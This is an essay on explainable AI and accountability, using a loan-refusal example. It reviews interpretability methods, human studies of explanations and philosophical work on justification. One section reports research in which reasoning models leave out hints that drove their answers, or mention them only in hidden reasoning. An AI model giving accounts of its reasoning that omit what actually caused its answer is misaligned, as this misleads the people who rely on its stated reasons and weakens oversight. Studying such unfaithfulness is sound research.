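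In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, a feature that had changed outscored one that hadn't about 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the figure fell to 52 percent, which is close to guessing.

The poor results may not reflect a flaw in SHAP. The scores explained a probe, while the interventions measured effects on the language model, so a score could be accurate for the probe but not for the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who use such scores usually want to know about the model. A lender would have the same problem if it trained a simple model to imitate its network and then used the simple model to explain decisions to applicants.

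### A simple model of a complicated network

Even a correct list of 12 neurons doesn't say what they compute. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural method uses two intermediate variables:

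- S₁: do the first two objects match?
- S₂: do the last two objects match?

The answer is "yes" if S₁ and S₂ have the same value, and "no" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does this with numbers in place of objects. For inputs x₁ to x₄, the neurons in its first layer compute

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

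If x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; otherwise, one of them is positive. So "h₁ equals h₂" corresponds to S₁, and "h₃ equals h₄" corresponds to S₂. Later layers turn the four activations into an answer.

To test this description, researchers use interchange interventions. They take the activations that are supposed to represent one variable, copy them from a run on a second input into a run on the first, and check whether the output is what the simple model predicts. This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Here is an example:

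| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | S₁ | S₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| Second input: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| First input, with h₁ and h₂ copied from the second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |

The network outputs "no" for both inputs. The simple model predicts that the mixture will produce "yes", and it does. This is better evidence for the simple model than correct answers to ordinary inputs, which a network could produce by some other method.

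The general requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the simple model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model, and τ translates activations into the simple model's variables. In other words, running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the simple model and running that. Researchers usually test a sample of interventions and report the percentage that come out as predicted, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

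Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they couldn't find separate groups of neurons for S₁ and S₂. The simple model fitted only after they rotated the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a mixture of many neurons.

If someone did the same for the lender's language model, the simple model might be the old rule, "refuse if M or U", with M and U now standing for patterns of activity. An auditor could copy the pattern for a missed payment from B's run into the run of C, whom the language model approved, and see whether the language model then refuses C.

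### Too many explanations

But an auditor might find several simple models that pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first".

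They first looked for circuits, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret each in more than 500 ways on average. They also took two methods of computing "exclusive or" and searched for places in the network where the activations behaved like each method's intermediate variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each method.

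The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently from these toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why it would.

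Preferring the simplest explanation can still leave more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry in the network produces two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other.

It may not matter which explanation is right if they all make correct predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. B could accept any explanation that correctly identifies which changes would have reversed the refusal. An auditor may need more, because the program that began by checking payment history made the same decisions as the original rule, but A's refusal had a different cause in each.

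Another reply is that the explanations may only look different. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models doing a simple copying task with words that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, as if the models handled them separately. But connections found with one set of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of their performance. They conclude that their search for circuits was picking different examples from a family of interchangeable ones.

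Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether this would make circuits usable as legal evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and a provider might want to submit a circuit to meet this requirement. Mahale argues that if a circuit is used this way, two competent analysts studying the same system should reach compatible conclusions.

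The system was again GPT-2 Small, and the task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of choices that analysts had made in published work, such as how to ablate a part and how to measure success. About half produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how large the circuit was.

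Statements from two randomly chosen analyses differed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common, from 28 percent, attributed it to the late layers. When everyone used the same measure of success, the disagreement fell only to 59 percent. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed. The circuits didn't seem interchangeable either, because knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would.

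These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful analyst. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half the sentences right. Many of the disagreements were therefore between poor explanations. The study also covers only one model and one task. Still, a company that submits a circuit should say how many reasonable analyses agree with it. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of those analyses produce it, and the most common statement in this study fell far short of even the loosest threshold of 80 percent.

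### Translations that do the work themselves

Causal abstraction also depends on the translation τ. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers can use any translation, however complicated, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under fairly mild assumptions.

The proof assumes that each layer's activations retain all the information about the input, and that some setting of those activations will produce any given output. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and choose new activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The network passes the test perfectly, but the translation has done the computation that the test was meant to find in the network.

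Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They tested untrained language models, which had random settings and couldn't do the name-completion task. With a complicated translation, an algorithm for the task still matched these models with 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. When they restricted the translation to rotations and similar linear ones, the match became nearly perfect only after a model had finished training.

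Requiring linear translations therefore avoids the problem only if networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because there is no accepted way to decide how complicated a translation may be. A lender that could choose any translation could give any account it liked of the steps behind a refusal, as long as the account led to the same decisions.

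Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such claim is an explanation. A good explanation should help us predict what the system will do in new circumstances, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the data used to fit the translation.

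An auditor could test the simple model by having someone other than the lender choose new files and checking whether it still predicts the effects of interventions. The test would expose many bad explanations but wouldn't identify a single correct one.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation, which anyone can read. Many recent models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out some of what caused the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that misleading features of a question could influence models without appearing in their stated reasoning.

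In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, and wouldn't have switched by chance, the hint is a but-for cause of the answer. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

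In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such hints to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the models often failed to mention what had influenced them, and that they acknowledged some types of hint only 25 percent of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. There were 498 questions and six types of hint. Some hints appealed to a professor's opinion or an earlier answer, for example, and others presented the answer as leaked information. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young searched those responses for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", and looked separately at the reasoning and the final answer:

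| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in two thirds of these cases, though this share depended heavily on the type of hint. When a professor's opinion pointed to the wrong option, 59 percent of responses mentioned it in both the reasoning and the final answer. When the hint was improper information, 63 percent mentioned it only in the reasoning. The models also differed. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained a hint word, although 93 percent of its reasoning traces did.

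Searching for words is a crude method because a response can refer to a hint using words that aren't on Young's list, and listed words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with the hint. Young also counts a response as influenced whenever it chooses the wrong option the hint suggested, though a model might sometimes have chosen that option anyway.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study by Young, instead used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 percent of cases, ranging from 40 percent for one model to 90 percent for another. Classifying the same responses in a different way gave an average of 83 percent. These rates are higher than Anthropic's lowest figure, but they come from different models and judges, so they don't show that stated reasoning has become more faithful.

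A model's mention of a hint doesn't prove that its reasoning produced the answer, either. Young describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted errors into it or reworded it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer. The experiments resemble activation patching, except that the researchers changed text anyone can read.

### Miller's model of self

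Miller suggests that a system keep a second, simpler model of its own decision-making, used only for explanations. A chain of reasoning isn't quite a second model, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning can affect the answer. The short explanation in a final answer is closer to what Miller suggests, but Young's results show that it can leave out an influence that appears in the reasoning just before it and give what amounts to a justification instead.

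Whether a separate model would do better depends on how its developers built it. If they trained it only to match past decisions, it could learn the wrong causes. The rule "refuse if P" matches 740 of the original lender's 1,000 decisions, although the lender never used P. If the developers also tested the model on altered files, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend, they would discover the mistake. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard because it also requires the simple model's intermediate variables to respond to interventions as the network's do. A simple model that met this standard on new cases would be a model of self that an auditor could use.

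The lender doesn't need one to check a single stated reason. If its language model reads B's bank statements and gives a missed payment as the reason for refusing, the lender can remove the missed payment from the statements and run the model several more times. It can also change B's address to see whether the address affects the decision without appearing among the stated reasons. For A, it might have to remove both the missed payment and the high credit use.

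## Do people understand and use causal explanations?

A lender can find the true cause of its decision to refuse B and state it clearly, but B may still misunderstand it. Miller defines interpretability by what an observer can understand, so finding out whether an explanation works depends partly on experiments with people.

### Eight judges

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tried counterfactual explanations on eight sitting American state judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and on what conditions. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on nine factors, such as age and past failures to appear in court. The scores lead to a recommendation, which in this study ranged from A (least restrictive) to F.

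The researchers interviewed each judge over Zoom for about an hour and asked them to think aloud. For each invented defendant, the judge read the file and the recommendation and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge which single changes to the file would have led to a stricter or more lenient recommendation, and asked if the judge wanted to revise the decision.

At first the judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. One asked whether the defendant now had only one failure to appear. Several couldn't understand how the same person's file could have changed in both directions at once. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions and ignored the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, [...] why would I change my decision?"

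After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then explain them well, but they still made the same mistake on the cases.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Judges know the but-for test, which concerns what would have happened if a defendant had *acted* differently. The explanations instead described what the tool would have recommended for a defendant with a different past. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without legal training. It was also small, with judges from only two states who each considered four or five invented cases. The judges announced a decision before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

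Ignoring the counterfactuals wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a judge has to answer for the decision about the defendant, not for how the tool works. But they could have helped a judge decide how much weight to give the recommendation. Only one judge described such a use, saying that if one small change altered the recommendation a lot, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math". Misreading the counterfactuals is more worrying, because a judge could detain someone over a conviction that doesn't exist.

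B is in a different position because B wants to know about the lender's decision, which the counterfactual describes. But B could still draw too broad a conclusion from it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews research in which people misinterpreted explanations, for example by treating an explanation of one decision as a general rule. If B hears that the model would have approved the loan without the missed payment, B might tell a friend that anyone who pays on time gets a loan, when the model might still reject that friend for high credit use.

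### "Because" and "if"

Psychologists often use "causal explanation" for statements with "because" and treat counterfactuals as a separate kind of explanation. Both name a cause, so experiments that compare them test different ways of wording a causal explanation.

In Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), *Features of Explainability*, 127 people learned how an app decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they had a full stomach. In 40 training cases, participants guessed the app's decision and then saw the right answer, worded in one of three ways:

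- **Counterfactual:** John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units, not 4.
- **Causal:** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **No explanation:** John is over the limit.

They then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases, without any feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

| | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
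| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations, but not significantly better than the causal group. However, it was much more satisfied and trusting than the causal group. People who got "because" statements were, if anything, less satisfied than people who got no explanation.

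This may be because "he drank 4 units" only repeats a number from the file, while the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been few enough. The explanations in the experiment differ in how much information they give as well as in wording. The gap might be smaller for a missed payment, which has only one alternative. Participants also found yes/no facts easier to learn from than quantities. Between the two phases, their accuracy improved for gender and stomach fullness, but not for weight, units or drinking time.

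Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, repeated the comparison with a similar alcohol app and an app about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals. In their first experiment, 177 people rated explanations of 16 decisions and then predicted 16 new decisions. Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than "because" statements, but predicted equally well with either. They got 66 percent right for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

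The second experiment put participants closer to the position of someone affected by a decision. Another 173 people imagined being the person in each new case and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Overall, their choices matched the app's decisions more often if they had seen counterfactuals. Celar and Byrne conclude that counterfactuals can help people make their own decisions.

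In Celar and Byrne's detailed results, the counterfactual group made the right choice about 15 percentage points more often than the causal group when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. So people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to drive or handle the chemical in both situations, and at least part of their advantage may come from greater willingness to take a risk. Celar and Byrne instead suggest that explanations work better when they mention the bad outcome. If so, a refused applicant might learn more from "we refused the loan because you missed a payment" than from hearing what would have led the lender to approve it.

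Two further experiments, with 370 people, used apps that were always wrong and gave backwards explanations, such as saying that a man was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. People judging the alcohol app found these explanations unhelpful and relied on their own knowledge, while people judging the chemicals app, who had no such knowledge, rated the explanations as more helpful. Whether the explanations used "because" or "if" made no significant difference. To most applicants, a credit model is probably more like the chemicals app, so B is unlikely to spot a false explanation just by reading it.

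All these participants were volunteers considering invented cases, and none had actually been refused anything. Warren and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which people judged how fair decisions were. Explanations of how a different input would have changed the result made decisions seem fairer and helped people notice when a particular decision was unfair. Noticing unfair decisions is useful for accountability, but a lender might be more interested in making its decisions seem fair.

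### Feeling that you understand

Most people can't check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so it would help if unfaithful explanations felt less clear. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy line graphs into two classes. Highlighting on each graph was supposed to show which part the AI had used. For one group the highlighting was entirely correct. For the others it overlapped with the right part by 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's classification of 20 more graphs, using only the highlighted graphs.

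| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

The 85 percent group got 62.5 percent right, which wasn't clearly different from the group with perfect highlighting. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 75 percent right and most people were close to guessing, but well over a third still said they understood. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, and then only at 0.28 to 0.43.

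Even perfect explanations didn't work for everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used; nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found none. So "understanding the cause of a decision" could mean predicting what the system will do or saying why it does it, and a person may be able to do one without the other. Applicant B needs to be able to say why, because a complaint has to name the entry that is wrong.

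*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports a similar gap. As the researchers added noise, people became worse at predicting a system that judged the sentiment of sentences, but they still felt it was just as predictable. The paper suggests that participants mistook their own opinions about the sentences for knowledge of the system. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

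The most striking case involves explanations written by language models. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and maths questions with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to judge whether each answer was right, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each person saw one of five things:

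| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Said it helped them see how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

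After the first model had answered, a different model wrote an argument that the answer was right. This argument was a justification in Miller's sense and had no connection to how the first model had reached its answer. Yet it made people feel they could see how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation did, and it led them to accept more wrong answers.

Only adding arguments for and against clearly helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. This result is only suggestive, because each group had just 25 people. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is about seven answers.

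The feeling of understanding can affect trust even when it's mistaken. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel that they understood an AI's decisions better and made them trust it more, and the increase in felt understanding statistically accounted for the increase in trust. A lender could therefore increase applicants' trust with explanations that feel clear, whether or not they accurately describe how the decisions were made.

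The mismatch can also go the other way. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals made people better at predicting an AI's decisions without reliably making them more confident. Because feeling is an unreliable guide in both directions, an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's letters work should ask applicants to predict what the model would do with an altered file, which would be much more informative than asking whether they found the letter clear.

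### Evidence instead of recommendations

Explanations have a poor record of improving decisions. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies, which found that people given an AI's output with an explanation did not perform significantly better than people given the output alone. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Perceived System Predictability*, found no significant difference between types of explanation.

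Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, blames the way these systems help people. He imagines two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But most AI tools for decision-makers are like Bluster. Miller includes tools that give contrastive explanations, because they only explain why the recommendation is better than the alternatives.

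Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a doctor examines a patient's skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing between them. The doctor picks one to consider, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. For basal cell carcinoma, the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against. The doctor then looks at the other possibilities and decides.

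Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller recommends evaluative AI only for fairly important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to think. He admits that people who ignore recommendations might also ignore evidence, and that they may dislike the extra effort.

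Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believe was the first controlled test. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

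| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score measures accuracy and penalises people for being confident when they are wrong. By this measure, people did best with evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those with evidence on all three prices mentioned the evidence more often. But they also followed misleading evidence. For one house, all of them chose "medium" when the true answer was "high".

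The result depends on how often the model is wrong. If people agreed and disagreed at the same rates with a model that was right nine times out of ten, those who saw its prediction would be correct at least 74 percent of the time, compared with at most 73 percent for those who saw evidence on all three prices. Palod and colleagues also used an AI that was wrong half the time, so their results have the same limitation.

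In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who explored the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who just got a recommendation.

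The groups differed in how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell the two answers apart from their readiness to say yes:

- ability: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is how often the person says yes when the theme is present, F is how often they say yes when it isn't, and Z converts these rates into standard deviations. A lower c means the person says yes more readily.

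Relative to people who had no help, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who got a recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who got a recommendation with an explanation. It did not differ significantly between people who explored evidence without a recommendation and people who had no help. Participants who knew more about such puzzles solved them better, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

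Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. If the task were identifying suspects, it would mean more false accusations for the same overall accuracy. However, people without help were very reluctant to say yes, so the lower thresholds were closer to neutral. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

Independent research offers some support for giving people evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an AI helped people check factual claims, and participants could open two documents containing the evidence. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Whatever kind of explanation they received, participants found the evidence useful more often than any other information, and some used it to catch errors in the AI's reasoning.

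Evidence of this kind doesn't have to be causal. Le and colleagues calculated how strongly a fact x supports a hypothesis h like this:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

In the lender's records, 70 percent of refused applicants live in the postcode, compared with 20 percent of approved ones. The postcode therefore counts as evidence of a refusal, with a weight of log 3.5, although the lender's rule never uses it. This wasn't a problem in the house experiment, because the model made its predictions by combining these same weights. For other models, the weights could support a sensible guess about what happened without showing what the model did.

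That may be enough for a loan officer judging whether B will repay, but it won't answer B's question about why the lender refused. Miller's proposal is for people making decisions, and he says explainable AI still has other uses, including regulation.

### Which of Miller's findings apply to machines?

Miller argues that all four of his earlier findings still apply to evaluative AI. The experiments support some of them better than others.

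The evidence is strongest for contrastive explanation. People tend to prefer counterfactuals to "because" statements, and an explanation can teach them more if it addresses the alternative they had in mind. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024). Their system predicted a person's likely answer and explained how the AI's reasoning differed from it. People's own decision-making skills improved more than they did with ordinary explanations, which justified only the AI's choice, and their decisions were no less accurate.

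But contrastive explanations don't guarantee understanding. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which contrastive rules helped users identify the decisive factor and feel that they understood. But the users were no better at predicting the app's advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. The judges' experience suggests that contrastive explanations can also fail by addressing a different choice from the one the user faces. The judges were deciding whether to release or detain a particular person, while the explanations contrasted one recommendation with another.

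Palod and colleagues' participants rated the model's full reasoning the least helpful, which fits the finding that people select a few causes. But the short argument they liked best also misled them the most.

The interviews with judges give some support to Miller's view of explanation as a conversation. The researchers discovered the misunderstanding only because the judges were talking to them. A judge reading a printed report, or an applicant reading a lender's letter, would have nobody to ask.

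Miller's claim that causes make better explanations than probabilities matters most to the argument about accountability, but these experiments hardly test it. Warren and colleagues, and Celar and Byrne, compared two wordings that both name a cause. Neither team gave participants a statistic, such as the share of people in the postcode whom the lender refuses. Researchers could test the claim by giving one group the causes of a lender's refusals and another group the refusal rates, then asking both to predict the lender's decisions on altered files.

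## Is knowing the cause enough for accountability, and is it always needed?

Suppose B receives an accurate letter from the lender, understands it, and has someone rerun the model to confirm that the missed payment caused the refusal. B can still object that one missed payment shouldn't cost anyone a loan. Rerunning the model won't answer this objection, because B is now asking for a justification.

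Many philosophers separate motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not they moved anyone. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man called John who gives blood because he knows that the blood service will test it for a disease he may have. His wish to be tested explains why he gave blood, but it's a bad reason, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk. A lending model has no motives, but the cause of its output can also be a bad reason to refuse someone a loan.

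### What decision-makers owe

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their interests in institutions they can't avoid. This involves influencing the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations are best for planning, while accountability usually calls for a normative explanation, which states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. B's normative explanation might be "We refuse anyone who has missed a payment, because these people often default."

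Even the causal explanations that Vredenburgh recommends for planning are about what generally leads people to repay loans, not about B's refusal. Their purpose is to help applicants become better borrowers, not just be rated as better by the model.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same information wouldn't have known what to do with it. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score may not realise that the employer used the score to judge trustworthiness, or that this use is doubtful.

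This is a good argument that people need more than a cause, but it doesn't justify leaving the cause out. Behm's father needed to know about the test before he could complain about it.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. People who hold power over others must use it properly and have the right to use it, and the community must be able to check both. In Lazar's example, a town picks 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, that person cannot tell whether the constable has any authority. Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give the constables authority.

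On this view, a lender must be able to explain its decisions if the community asks, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow. It doesn't have to explain every refusal, and an explanation of the system as a whole may be enough. Lazar mostly wants normative explanations, covering the rules, evidence and reasons behind decisions, but also says accountability requires causal explanations, which must "surface the causal role of the people who actuated those systems."

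Neither version of the thesis mentions these causes. A lender could list everything in its model that caused it to refuse B without naming the manager who decided that one missed payment was enough for a refusal. Bovens's forum would want that name because it has to question someone.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", and that using an opaque system sometimes violates them. These duties concern both what the decision-maker knows and what they do. If this is right, a lender who relies on a model without knowing whether it takes the relevant facts into account may wrong B before anyone asks for an explanation. A good justification written afterwards wouldn't undo that wrong.

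Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, whether it is meant to explain a specific bureaucratic decision or to satisfy the demands of public reason.

### Does it matter which reason the lender acted on?

People can judge whether a reason is good without knowing whether it was the reason acted on, though a defender of causal explanation might deny this. A credit expert, for example, can judge whether missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan without knowing anything about B's lender. But without knowing anything about the lender, the expert can't judge whether it acted properly.

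Babic and colleagues think that knowing the cause of a decision matters much less than people assume. They compare an AI system to a trial judge whose decision goes to appeal. The appeal court examines the reasons in the written judgment, not whether the judge, a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same decision, and judges may not know their own motives. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions should have a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

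They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, and call this an extreme exception. But the exception is awkward for their argument. Two lenders might both refuse B and cite the missed payment, when the first refused because of the payment and the second refused because of B's religion and looked for a respectable reason afterwards. Both refusals are equally justifiable on the facts in B's file, but B has a serious complaint only against the second lender, and would need to know the cause of the refusal to make that complaint.

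Babic and colleagues also describe an otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it more. But people would be right to trust this one less, and they would find out about the car only by learning what influences the decisions. Someone asked to justify a patient's place in the queue could cite medical need and never mention the car. Outcome statistics would reveal the problem only if somebody had recorded what patients drive.

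Lazar gives another reason to care: a decision-maker who reaches the right decision for the wrong reason has been lucky, and everyone else who depends on them is still at risk. Machine learning makes this more likely because it is good at finding correlations. Lazar says that when the question is whether a bad outcome would be someone's fault, a correlation is the wrong basis for the decision, even if the prediction is accurate.

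Vredenburgh also says that accountability doesn't usually require knowing the motives behind a particular decision, because knowing the general rule is often enough. The Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it wrongly sent debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

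But the campaigners publicised the method the system actually used. If the government had announced a sensible rule but kept averaging incomes, knowing the announced rule wouldn't have helped anyone find the mistake. A normative explanation of this kind therefore includes the causal claim that the stated rule produced the decisions. Vredenburgh also insists that explanations be true, because people can't use false ones to correct mistakes.

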